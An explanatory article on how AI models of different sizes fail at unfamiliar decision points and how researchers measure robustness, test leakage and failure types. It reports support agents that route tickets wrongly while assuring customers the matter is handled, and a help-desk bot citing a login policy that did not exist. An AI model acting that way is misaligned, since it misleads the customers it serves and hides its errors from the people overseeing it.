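# How AI Models of Different Sizes Fail in Unfamiliar Situations, and How Such Failure Is Measured

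## What is an unfamiliar decision point, and what would it mean to fail differently?

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how text continues. Companies use these models to answer questions and, increasingly, as agents that use software tools step by step to look up records, change a booking or write code. Eventually, users give a model a situation that its training covered barely or not at all. Larger models make fewer mistakes than smaller ones on most tests, but the mistakes they still make may also be of a different kind. That difference would matter in practice because a company notices an agent that has got stuck much sooner than one that has done the wrong thing without any sign of trouble.

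### A request that no rule covers

Suppose a software company's customer needs an export of audit logs, the records of who did what in an account, and a support agent has to assign the ticket to a team. No current rule specifies the team. An old note does, but it is marked as no longer applicable. The agent should leave the team field alone or pass the ticket to a person.

The agent can stall by repeatedly searching the same documents, sending the customer the same holding reply, or giving up early. It can act inconsistently, sending the same ticket to one team on the first attempt and to another on the second. Or it can make a confident error, such as choosing the team named in a note that no longer applies and telling the customer that the problem is being handled.

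*Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) tested this ticket. The researchers deleted the clause about audit logs from a fictional company's documents, then had seven AI models each read the documents and build a support agent from them. Agents from six of the seven builders failed every ticket that depended on the missing clause. They sent each one to the team named in the retired note and assured the customer that it had gone there. All the agents ran on the same underlying model, so the result shows how common a confident error can be, but not how model size affects it.

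*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) reports inconsistent action in a test of three models on a simulated airline help desk, with four attempts at each task. In one task, a customer wants to exchange a round trip to one New York airport for nonstop flights to another, and the written policy does not settle whether the agent may do this by cancelling and rebooking. GPT-5 told the customer on one attempt that the policy did not let it cancel, but on another it read the same conditions as limits on the refund.

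A customer support case illustrates stalling. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, quotes a customer of the coding tool Cursor who got the same canned reply several times, probably from a machine, while the fault persisted. The same help desk had also produced another of the three failures when its bot explained a spate of unexpected logouts by citing a new login policy that did not exist.

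### Decision points, and who says what is right

A decision point is a moment when a model must commit to an answer or action, ask for help, or decline. Help-desk tests contain many of them. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) gives an agent a database, tools that read and change it, and a written policy, while a second language model plays the customer. At the end, a program compares the database with the one final state that the test's makers consider correct, and checks whether the agent gave the customer the required information. The policy usually also covers when to decline or ask for help. Under the telecom rules in *τ²-Bench* (2025), the agent must refuse requests that break policy, and transfer the customer to a person only when the request lies outside what the agent can do.

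This scoring works as long as the rules pick out one right action, but at an unfamiliar decision point they may not. Cao found that the policy allowed more than one defensible reading in seven of 50 airline tasks. GPT-5 succeeded in 32.1% of attempts on those tasks, against 64.5% on the rest, while the two weaker models' success rates were only about five points lower. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes how such a failure can happen. A customer holds a ticket in a class that the airline does not allow anyone to modify, and the correct response in the test is to refuse. But the policy permits a cabin upgrade, and upgraded tickets can change flights, so the model proposed upgrading the ticket and then changing the flight. The test counted this as a failure. Seven tasks is a small sample, but the result complicates comparisons between models, because a stronger model can look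 worse where the rules are ambiguous by finding options that the test's makers had not considered.

### Unfamiliar by degrees

A model's training distribution is the range of inputs and situations it was trained on, including how often each occurred. An unfamiliar situation, which researchers also call "novel" or "out-of-distribution", is one that is rare or absent in that distribution.

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) expresses the general idea as p_train ≠ p_test, meaning that situations have different probabilities in training and in use. This difference takes three main forms. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the right response to each stays the same, as when customers begin to write in an unfamiliar dialect. Under label shift, the proportions of right responses change, as when a storm makes a refund the right response to most calls. Under concept shift,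 the right response to the same request changes, as when the company rewrites its refund rule and a previously correct answer becomes wrong.

Each of these can be slight or severe. A new wording of a known request is the easiest for a model to handle, followed by a new combination of known requests, a new rule, and a new kind of task. *OMEGA* (2025) tests a similar progression in mathematics, from more complex instances of a known problem type, to combinations of skills learned separately, to problems that need a new strategy. After extra training, models from the Qwen family improved notably on the more complex instances, to a limited extent on the combinations, and hardly at all on the problems that need a new strategy.

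Unfamiliarity can also be measured numerically. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compares groups of prompts that real people sent to chatbots. It uses MAUVE, a score of overlap between two bodies of text that approaches 0 as they become less alike. Prompts from different periods scored 0.54 on average, and prompts from different places scored 0.05. The paper also compares models trained on prompts from elsewhere with models trained on prompts from the test's own setting. On average, a judge preferred the answers of the models trained on the test's own setting in 73% of comparisons, which does not mean that the other models were 73% less accurate.

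It is hard to know what the largest models have already seen in training. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by training a toy model from scratch on simple stories without typing errors, then testing it on stories with errors in a chosen share of the words. Nobody has that control over a commercial model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that such a model may look robust because the test resembles its training text. It may still fail when a tool, a law or a hidden assumption changes.

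### Unfamiliar is not the same as difficult

Shift ciphers help separate unfamiliarity from difficulty. A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Internet forums often use a shift of 13 (rot-13) to hide spoilers, while a shift of two (rot-2) is rare. The procedure is the same for both, and rot-2 needs less counting, if anything. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), both models tested, including GPT-4, decoded rot-13 significantly better than rot-2. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) found that OpenAI's o1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, was much less sensitive to how common a task was, but still showed the effect on harder versions.

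A more recent experiment shows that familiarity matters most on problems that are both hard and well known. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave known mathematics problems new numbers and wording but kept the computation the same. On AIME 2024, a demanding American school competition whose problems have circulated widely, the average score of 16 models fell from 84.46% to 70.25%, and every model scored lower. Scores barely changed on GSM8K, which is famous but easy, or on Beyond-AIME, which is hard but less known. Models did not need familiarity to solve the easy problems, and they had little familiarity with the obscure ones.

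Human intuition about difficulty is a poor guide to where models will fail. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah (2026) put quiz questions to 30 models whose weights are public. All 30 correctly answered a question about the diameter of the golden sphere at Auroville, a township in India, but only four correctly answered one about what is on the pin that Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, receives from a merchant. In a small pilot, people's scores declined gradually as questions on a topic got harder, whereas models that were weak on a topic did about equally badly at every level. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that human and model difficulty diverge as reasoning ability rises, so the mismatch may be growing.

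### What "larger" can mean

Strictly speaking, a larger model has more parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. People also call a model larger or stronger if its developers used more computation to train it, or if it scores higher on tests, came out later, or reasons longer before answering.

A model's size, training computation and test scores need not rise together. Training computation is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes as much computation to train as one ten times its size trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Larger models also don't always score higher. In the English part of the quiz by Mosolova and Seddah, Salamandra-7B answered 59% of questions correctly and OLMo-3.1-32B answered 45%. However, the researchers scored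 the probability that each model gave to four fixed options, which may not suit every model equally.

These senses are easy to confuse because companies often keep parameter counts secret, and because a firm's newer flagship tends to be ahead on several of them at once. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* separates two of them. On short factual questions, the small models gpt-4o-mini and o1-mini got fewer right than the larger gpt-4o and o1-preview. But both o1 models declined to answer more often than both GPT-4o models, so declining varied with reasoning rather than size. Anyone who had compared only gpt-4o-mini with o1-preview would have attributed both differences to size. The length of reasoning can even vary within one model. Claude Opus 4.5, from Anthropic, has an "effort" setting that changes how much it writes before answering without changing its parameters.

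### Why the same model can answer differently twice

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the program running the model draws one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the program always picks the most probable token, so the same question should get the same answer.

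In practice, a model at temperature zero often gives different responses to the same request. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which a large Qwen model received one request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The texts differed because computers round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of the result. That order depends on how many other customers' requests the server is handling at the same moment. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, those last digits determine which one the model picks. With software that fixed the order, all 1,000 texts were identical.

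For an agent, a small early difference can lead to a different action, and in help-desk tests the simulated customer also varies from run to run. Researchers therefore have to give the model the same decision several times to detect inconsistency. When Cao did so, success varied 1.62 times as much between attempts on the seven tasks with unsettled rules as on the others. Part of this gap comes from how the tasks were selected. Only tasks that some model had failed could be among the seven, while the comparison group kept tasks that every model always solved, which show no variation.

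### Failure rate and failure mix

The failure rate is how often a model fails. The failure mix is the share of its failures that belongs to each kind. The two can diverge widely. In an invented example, two models face the same 100 unfamiliar decisions, and each failed decision counts once.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 30 (50% of failures) | 4 (20%) |
| Inconsistent actions | 20 (33%) | 6 (30%) |
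| Confident errors | 10 (17%) | 10 (50%) |
| All failures | 60 | 20 |

The large model fails a third as often as the small one. It stalls and acts inconsistently less often but makes the same number of confident errors, so their share of failures rises from a sixth to half. An engineer who reads only the failure reports will conclude that the large model is the more overconfident of the two. A customer has reason to conclude the opposite. If every correct decision also seems confident, and inconsistent ones are excluded, 10 of the small model's 50 confident decisions are wrong (20%), compared with 10 of the large model's 90 (11%).

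Real models can show the reverse pattern, in which the failure rate stays steady but the mix of failures changes. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly, declined 1% and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, declined 52% and got 26% wrong. If declining counts as a failure, the failure rates are almost equal, at 76% and 78%. But wrong answers make up 99% of o4-mini's failures and a third of gpt-5-thinking-mini's. The models come from different generations, so training may explain the change even if size played no part. Whether declining counts as a failure also depends on the decision. It does on SimpleQA, because every question has an answer, but on the audit-log ticket declining was correct.

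### Four possible answers

Larger models may fail in the same ways as small ones, but less often. In the invented example, 20 failures split in the small model's proportions would be 10 stalls, about seven inconsistent actions and about three confident errors. *Blind Spots* (2026), a comparison of small and frontier models on command-line tasks, partly supports this idea. Every model's most frequent faults included repeating steps, ignoring the task's specification and weak checking. But each of these faults appeared in a larger share of the small models' failed runs, so the mix of faults was not quite the same across sizes.

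The failures that remain could instead be more erratic, with a larger model's mistakes changing between attempts where a smaller model's repeat. Or they could be more confident. OpenAI suggests that a small model may more easily recognize when a question is beyond it, since a model with partial knowledge of a subject has to estimate whether that knowledge is enough. Confident errors can also make up a larger share of failures merely because stalls disappear first as models get larger. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small agents tend to repeat a tool call that has just failed, and that this tendency weakened with size in every model family tested, though the largest model had only 1.7 billion parameters.

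The last possibility is that the pattern depends on the task. Cao audited a retail help desk alongside the airline and found two gaps in the retail desk's written policy. Neither affected any task, because the retail tools rejected every action that would have exploited them. The airline's tools leave much of that checking to the agent, so the gaps in the airline's policy did matter. Comparing models only at the retail desk would not have revealed the problem.

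## How do researchers test models on the unfamiliar and compare sizes fairly?

Outsiders can seldom tell whether a test is unfamiliar to a model. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report that most models have no public figures on how much their training data overlap with the tests, and that third parties cannot measure the overlap. Researchers therefore look for signs that a test has leaked into the training data, or build tests that are unlikely to have leaked.

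### Why leaks distort size comparisons

When test items leak into training data, memorization can look like a benefit of size, because larger models can gain much more from the leak than smaller ones. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on the same data, then continued training saved copies with translation test items mixed in. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. When the leaked items included the answers, the larger model's score rose by up to 30 points and the smaller one's by up to about nine.

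In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency in much smaller models whose training text included up to 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. The gains vanished when they reworded the problems or changed the numbers, which suggests that the models had memorized the text word for word.

Rewording a test does not remove the effect of every leak, though. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote new database and programming tasks with four possible answers and made the right one impossible to work out. One copy of each model learned the answers to half of the tasks and another copy learned the rest, so Singh could compare a copy that had seen the answer with one that had not on every task. Seeing the answer raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, and gains of at least 2.8 points remained after Singh reworded or restructured the tasks.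 The models had learned to link a task's code to its answer, and they could still use that link after the rewording. Gemma 4 31B gained more than the smaller Mistral 7B on the database tasks but less on the programming tasks, so researchers cannot correct a leaked test by subtracting a standard amount for each model size.

### Looking for leaks

Researchers who have the training data can search it for test items. Kocyigit and colleagues looked for runs of eight tokens that a test item shared with the training text. They removed the item if the longest match covered more than 70% of the original sentence or of its translation. About 10% of the items were already in the public data they used. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) adds searches for near-duplicates and for tasks with the same meaning, because a search for exact text can miss a paraphrase.

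An outsider who can see the probabilities that a model gives to each token can also check for leaked test items with CoDeC, a method used in *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026). CoDeC compares the model's confidence in a test item with and without extra examples in the prompt. Extra examples usually make a model more confident about new material, but they disrupt its recall of memorized material. The leak score is the share of items on which confidence falls.

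Methods that rely on signs of memorization work poorly on reasoning models. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried ten detection methods on models they had deliberately trained on half of each test. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random leaked item above a random unleaked one, so 50% is no better than chance. Several methods reached about 73% on a model that had just learned from leaked questions and worked answers. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems correctly. This weakened the signs of the leak, but the model still scored five points higher than one trained without it. When the leak came at the very end of an advanced reasoning model's training, almost every method performed at chance.

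Later training can also reveal the effect of a leak. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), including five copies of a test in the initial training text gave models no consistent advantage. But after post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems, a gap of more than 2% appeared in nearly every case. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no detection method consistently reliable across kinds of leak, levels of access and stages of training. Finding no leak with a detector is therefore only weak evidence that there was none, and much depends on how researchers design the test.

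### Designs for unfamiliar tests

The simplest design tests models on material newer than their training data. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes an early example in which GPT-4's performance showed a "cliff like decline" on medium and hard competition problems published after its training data ended. This design rules out memorization of those exact problems, but the type of problem may still be familiar, since new exams resemble old ones. The new problems may also have been harder. And problems stop being new once later models train on them, so if a large model's training data end later than a small one's, the large model may have already seen problems that are new to the small one.

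Another design keeps a familiar task but changes one rule. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, did this with 11 tasks. For example, they asked models to add in base 9 instead of base 10, run programs in a version of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero, and judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. A model that has learned a general procedure should do about as well under the new rule, but GPT-4 and three other models of the time did consistently worse.

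The researchers also checked whether each model had understood the change, for instance by asking which number comes next in base 9. A model that passes this check but gets the sums wrong understands the rule but can't apply it reliably. The design can still exaggerate the effect of unfamiliarity if the new rule makes the task harder, as base 11 arguably does by adding a digit, or understate it if the new rule is less rare than it seems. The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to base 10.

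*MemoReason* (2026) separates the effect of unfamiliar names from the effect of conflicts with memory. The researchers replaced real entities in documents with fictitious ones, then asked models questions about the text. All nine models did significantly worse when the replacement changed the answer, but only three did significantly worse when the answer stayed the same.

Separating unfamiliarity from difficulty can be hard. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) posed the same 80 problems in ordinary programming languages and in esoteric ones, which people mostly invent as curiosities. Top models solved every problem in Python or JavaScript, but the frontier models tested early in 2026 scored only 0–11% in the esoteric languages. Some of that gap must come from difficulty. Brainfuck, one of the five esoteric languages, has only eight commands, so even a fluent programmer needs many more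 steps.

Researchers can also generate new tasks by computer. In one game in *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a program picks a secret number, explains the rules in plain or reworded form, and answers the model's questions. The model cannot have memorized the answer, but it may know the game well. In *Witness*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) also generate new rules. The player must find a path across a grid and discover the rules that govern it. Software writes two independent versions of each rule and compares them. It discards levels that random play would solve too often, and a language model plays the finished game to check that its rule can be discovered. The researchers keep 17 games private to protect them from leaks, but this also stops outsiders from checking those games for faults. The novelty check compares each rule only with others in the collection,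 so a similar rule may have appeared in a model's training text.

Researchers hide the rules of a game to test whether a model can work out an unfamiliar situation, because a stated rule tests only whether it can follow an odd instruction. In one game in *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), for example, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted. Ten of the benchmark's games repeat exactly, while ten others keep the core rule but change the visible situation. A model that improves only on the repeated games has probably memorized moves without learning the rule. In *DiG-bench* (2026), people and AI agents are both told that they must discover the rules, so neither group starts with the wrong idea of the task.

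A low score on such a game may not come from unfamiliarity. Ning and colleagues tested this by giving models the rules of eight public games. They used the scoring method from ARC-AGI-3, a set of hidden-rule games, which rewards solving levels in few actions compared with people. Anthropic's Opus 5 rose from 59.9 to 97.8, so most of its difficulty had been discovering the rules. Qwen3.8-27B rose only from 8.0 to 10.1, and general advice of the same length raised it to 9.1. It could hardly play even when it knew the rules, so its low score is poor evidence of how it handles unfamiliar rules.

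The mildest tests change a tool or the wording of a request. For the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), government AI safety institutes removed either the Python tool or the command-line tools from two agents without updating the instructions. Success rates fell only slightly because the agents found workarounds, such as running Python from the command line. But on one set of tasks, losing the Python tool multiplied one agent's token use by 13 and the other's by 120, so success rates alone would have missed most of the effect.

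### Four ways to measure a drop

Researchers often measure robustness by the drop in accuracy from the familiar version of a test to the unfamiliar one. Suppose a small model falls from 60% to 40% and a large one from 90% to 75%. Which model is more robust depends on how the researcher measures the drop.

| Measure of the drop | Small model | Large model | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points of accuracy lost | 20 | 15 | Large |
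| Share of successes lost | 33% | 17% | Large |
| Errors multiplied by | 1.5 | 2.5 | Small |
| Log-odds lost | 0.81 | 1.10 | Small |

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of successes divided by failures. The large model's log-odds fall from ln(90/10), which is 2.20, to ln(75/25), which is 1.10, a drop of 1.10. The small model's fall from ln(60/40), which is 0.41, to ln(40/60), which is −0.41, a drop of 0.81 when calculated from the unrounded values.

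The right measure depends on the question. Percentage points give the number of extra failures per hundred tasks, which matters most to a company that pays for each failure. A team that repairs the large model's failures will care more that the team's workload has grown two and a half times. Log-odds suit questions about difficulty. In a common statistical model of exam results, the log-odds of success equal a person's ability minus the question's difficulty. If AI models follow the same pattern, a change that makes every task equally harder should lower each model's log-odds of success by the same amount. By that standard, the change affected the large model more.

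The measures sometimes agree. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two models on problems that contradict familiar rules, such as the usual order of operations in arithmetic. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the model with 7 billion parameters, and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the one with 3 billion. The larger model lost more points (33.6 against 28.2), more log-odds (1.44 against 1.16) and a slightly larger share of its successes. Its error rate grew by a factor of 2.3, compared with 1.8 for the smaller model. But it was still right more often under the changed rules, so a drop is hard to interpret without the accuracies before and after the change.

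### Floors and ceilings

All of these measures are unreliable when scores are close to zero or 100%. A model that starts at 6%, for example, cannot lose 20 points. When Ning and colleagues replaced the text drawing of the board in their private games with a raw grid, Moonshot's Kimi K3 fell from 24.6 to 8.7 and Qwen3.8-27B fell from 6.4 to 1.0. Qwen lost a third as many points as Kimi but a larger share of its score, 84% compared with 65%. When the researchers also removed the memory and other support, both models scored practically zero, which made the comparison useless.

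A model that fails most tasks can also look steady. The institutes in the joint exercise reworded the instructions for two sets of hacking tasks. On Cybench, where both agents succeeded about a tenth of the time or less, average success changed by at most 1.5 points. On the easier Intercode, it fell by up to 5.7 points. The smaller change on Cybench does not show that wording matters less on hard tasks, because the agents failed most of those tasks under every wording.

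On a test with four options per question, the floor is 25%, the score expected from random guessing. Singh's models scored almost exactly that before they learned any answers. A fall from 30% to 25% on such a test can therefore mean that a model has lost everything it had learned.

Models that score at the ceiling make too few errors to compare. If a model goes from one failure in 100 tasks to three, its error rate triples, but two unlucky answers could account for the change. A ceiling also hides differences in skill, as when several models solve every Python problem. Researchers can avoid both problems by including tasks of varied difficulty and checking that every model scores well above the minimum and well below the maximum on both versions.

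### Comparing kinds of failure at matched accuracy

Difficulty also affects how models fail. Suppose models of every size mostly stall on tasks far beyond their ability and mostly make confident errors on tasks almost within reach. A small model solves 20 of 100 tasks and stalls on 60 of the 80 it fails, or three quarters. A large model solves 60 of the same tasks and stalls on 10 of the 40 it fails, or one quarter. Researchers then give the small model 100 easier tasks. It solves 60, stalls on 10 and makes confident errors on 30, exactly like the large model. The apparent effect of size came from how hard the tasks were for each model.

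Real agents show some of this pattern. In the joint exercise, an AI that read the Intercode transcripts found that both agents repeated actions and stuck to one approach much more often on hard tasks than on easy ones.

Matching accuracy means giving the models different tasks, which may differ in more than difficulty. If the easier tasks are mostly lookups and the harder ones mostly negotiations, the type of task could create a difference in failures or hide one. Researchers therefore also need to compare failures on the same tasks. They should choose the matched tasks from one set of runs and count failures in another. Otherwise they will pick some tasks because the model happened to do well on them, and its accuracy will change when they run it again.

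### What else can pass for an effect of size

Models of different sizes often differ in their training too. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) examined scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Newer models seemed to make better use of the same amount of training computation, and high scores seemed to appear only at large scale. After the researchers adjusted for training on the kind of task in the exam, old and new models followed the same curve of accuracy against training computation, and accuracy began to rise at a much smaller scale.

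Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, compared a Qwen mathematics model with versions that had extra training in reasoning. The extra training seemed to add 27 points on average. The researchers then trained every model further, first on one question with its answer and then on the test questions without answers, rewarding responses that matched the model's own most common answer. The gap almost disappeared, although a version that had learned from a stronger model kept an advantage. This further training helps researchers compare underlying ability, but it would not suit a test of the unfamiliar because it makes the test questions familiar.

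The scaffold, the program that runs an agent, can change scores more than the choice of model does. A scaffold that let models write code raised Opus 5's score on the private *Witness* games from 30.6 to 68.1, and Qwen3.8-27B's from 6.4 to 26.6. Opus 5 gained more points, but the ratio of its score to Qwen's fell from nearly five to about two and a half. On most of the levels they solved with this scaffold, the models used programs that searched for or generated solutions, so the setups with and without it tested somewhat different skills.

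Temperature can mislead in the same way. In the joint exercise, one agent's success fell at high temperatures while the other's hardly changed. But the steadier agent also had settings that excluded unlikely tokens, which may explain its steadiness better than anything about the model. Token limits can also mislead. One agent ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, yet doubling the limit hardly helped, so the limit had not caused the failures.

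Researchers also need to repeat each task. The two agents had both successes and failures on 49% and 57% of the Intercode tasks, respectively, so the result of a single attempt would have depended heavily on luck. Uncertainty about the success rate shrank over the first five attempts and then leveled off. More attempts at the same tasks cannot replace more tasks, so Singh calculates uncertainty across tasks instead of individual attempts.

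Errors in a test distort comparisons of strong models the most, because they can account for a larger share of those models' failures. If five of a test's 100 tasks have wrong answer keys, those five can account for up to an eighth of the failures of a small model that fails 40 tasks, but up to half of the failures of a large model that fails ten. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a grading program had marked only about 70% of a mathematics test's reference solutions as correct. In one Intercode task, the instructions referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when it was actually named "encrypt.py", and the mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail.

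AI judges also make errors when they label what went wrong. In the joint exercise, they disagreed with human annotators on 15% to 41% of agent runs, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. In a side experiment, larger models generally behaved more safely than smaller ones, but one large model did worse on fraud tasks than a smaller model from the same family. The International Network suggests that the judge may have mislabeled the results, or the larger model may have been better at carrying out harmful requests.

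### A protocol for one model family

1. Choose models that differ in parameter count but share training data and post-training as far as the developer discloses. Record any known differences, such as a small model that learned from a larger one's answers.
2. Write each task in a familiar and an unfamiliar version of similar difficulty, keep the tasks private, and check separately that each model understands any new rule.
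3. Have people solve every task with the tools that the models will have, and repair or remove the faulty ones.
4. Run a pilot, and add easier or harder tasks until every model scores between roughly 20% and 80% on both versions.
5. Fix the scaffold, instructions, token limit and sampling settings, and run every task at least five times. Repeat part of the test with another scaffold and temperature to see whether the ranking changes.
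6. Publish both accuracies for each model, with the drop in points, the growth in errors and the loss in log-odds, and calculate uncertainty across tasks.
7. Hide the model's name from whoever labels the failures. If an AI judge does the labeling, have people check a sample from each model and report the disagreement for each size separately.
8. Compare the failure mix on the same tasks and again at matched accuracy, and attribute a difference to size only if it appears in both comparisons.

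## Does the drop on unfamiliar tasks shrink as models grow?

Researchers first studied this question with image classifiers, programs that name what a photograph shows. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new photographs for ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs than on the old ones, but the drop was slightly smaller for models that had done better on the old ones.

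### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports the same pattern in many more models and several other kinds of shift, such as wildlife photographs from cameras at new sites. When each model's accuracy on familiar data was plotted against its accuracy on shifted data, on a scale close to log-odds, the points fell near a straight line. Changing the network design, training for longer or adding more data of the same kind moved a model along the line but rarely off it.

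The line complicates measuring the drop in percentage points. Suppose a shift lowers every model's accuracy by exactly 1.0 in log-odds.

| Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy on shifted data | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 12 |
| 60% | 36% | 24 |
| 90% | 77% | 13 |
| 99% | 97% | 2 |

The shift to unfamiliar tasks lowers all four models' accuracy equally in log-odds, but the drop in percentage points doubles between the first model and the second and then almost disappears. A large model can therefore show a smaller drop than a small one just because its accuracy is closer to 100%.

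Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced a measure that allows for this. They fitted a curve, β, to the results of ordinary models and defined a model's effective robustness as

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − β(accuracy on familiar data)

In the example, the curve predicts that a model scoring 90% on familiar data will score 77% on unfamiliar data. If the model scores 83% instead, its effective robustness is six points. Most of the 204 models tested had little or no effective robustness on natural shifts. The main exceptions had trained on larger and more varied data. Greater size could therefore move a model up the curve or lift it above the curve, but only the second would make it more robust than its score on familiar data suggests.

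The line does not always hold. When Miller and colleagues tested classifiers that look for tumors in tissue slides, models with similar accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals differed widely on slides from a new one. Other models are much more accurate on unfamiliar data than the line predicts. Radford, Kim and colleagues reported in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) that CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on shifted versions of it. Adapting CLIP to ImageNet then raised its ImageNet accuracy by about nine points but slightly lowered its average accuracy on the shifted versions.

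CLIP's advantage may be due more to the measure than to the model, because ImageNet was not the data CLIP was familiar with. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) also accounted for accuracy on data like CLIP's own training images, and much of the advantage disappeared.

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) compared more than 350 language models on 16 sets of questions. In many cases, a model's accuracy on familiar questions was enough to predict its accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Models that answered from a prompt alone were more robust than models fully trained on the task, which resembles the result for CLIP. But Shi and colleagues' objection is even harder to answer for a modern chatbot, because outsiders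 do not know what it was trained on. If the familiar test leaked into the training data, it can also inflate the model's score on that test, which makes the model look less robust than it is.

### Agents in environments they did not train in

Researchers can control part of what is familiar to an agent by doing some of the training themselves. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this with two Qwen2.5 models, which have 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used five simulated environments: an online shop, a search engine for quiz questions, a household, a grid world and a game of crafting Minecraft items. They trained each model in one environment with reinforcement learning, then tested it in all five, with eight attempts at each task.

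Averaging their results over the five environments gives the following scores out of 100.

| | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 25.7 | 37.4 |
| After it, in the environment used for training | 76.4 | 78.9 |
| After it, in the other four environments | 29.0 | 40.8 |

The two models end up with almost the same score in environments where they have practiced, but the larger one scores 12 points higher in unfamiliar ones. Its score drops 38 points from familiar to unfamiliar environments, compared with 47 for the smaller model. The larger model's drop is also smaller by the other three measures: the share of its score lost, the change in its errors, and the change in its log-odds.

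However, training in one environment raised scores in the others by about the same amount for both models, an average of 3.4 points for the larger and 3.3 for the smaller. The larger model already led in unfamiliar environments before this training, and the smaller one caught up only in the environments it practiced in. The larger model's initial lead could come from greater general ability, or from text about these environments in Qwen's original training data, since all five are public and older than the models.

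The averages also hide large gains and losses. Practice with the search engine improved scores in the online shop by 7.7 points for the smaller model and 18.5 for the larger, which Xi and colleagues attribute to better search queries. Practice in the grid world cut the larger model's score in the shop from 28.6 to 10.3 but raised the smaller model's from 15.3 to 28.4. They attribute the drop to the grid world listing the available actions at every step, which an agent comes to depend on. That may be right, but it does not explain why only the larger model got worse at shopping. The smaller model's score did fall in the household, from 13.2 to 4.5.

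Skills transferred far more easily to harder tasks in the same environment than to a new environment with different actions and feedback. After the larger model practiced on only the easy shopping tasks, its score on the hard ones rose by 60 points. Feedback in the household environment was particularly unhelpful, because every invalid action produced the same message, "Nothing happens."

### Games without instructions

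ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize foundation, goes further by withholding the rules. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has to experiment to learn what each control does and what counts as winning. Later levels combine the same mechanics into harder puzzles. According to *Schema* (2026), 25 games are public, 55 are for tests the organizers run, and 55 are for competitions. People can solve all of them.

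*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report on the test, describes a score that compares the agent's number of actions with a baseline from people playing for the first time. For each level that the agent completes,

level score = (human actions ÷ agent actions)²

up to a maximum of 115%. An agent that takes 40 actions where the human baseline is 20 scores 25% on that level, and one that takes 200 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and the score for a whole game cannot exceed 100%.

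This makes the score quite different from a success rate. An agent could finish every level and still score about 50% if it took 1.4 times as many actions as the baseline. A score of 100% is also well above the human average, which OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates was 48% among testers on the public games.

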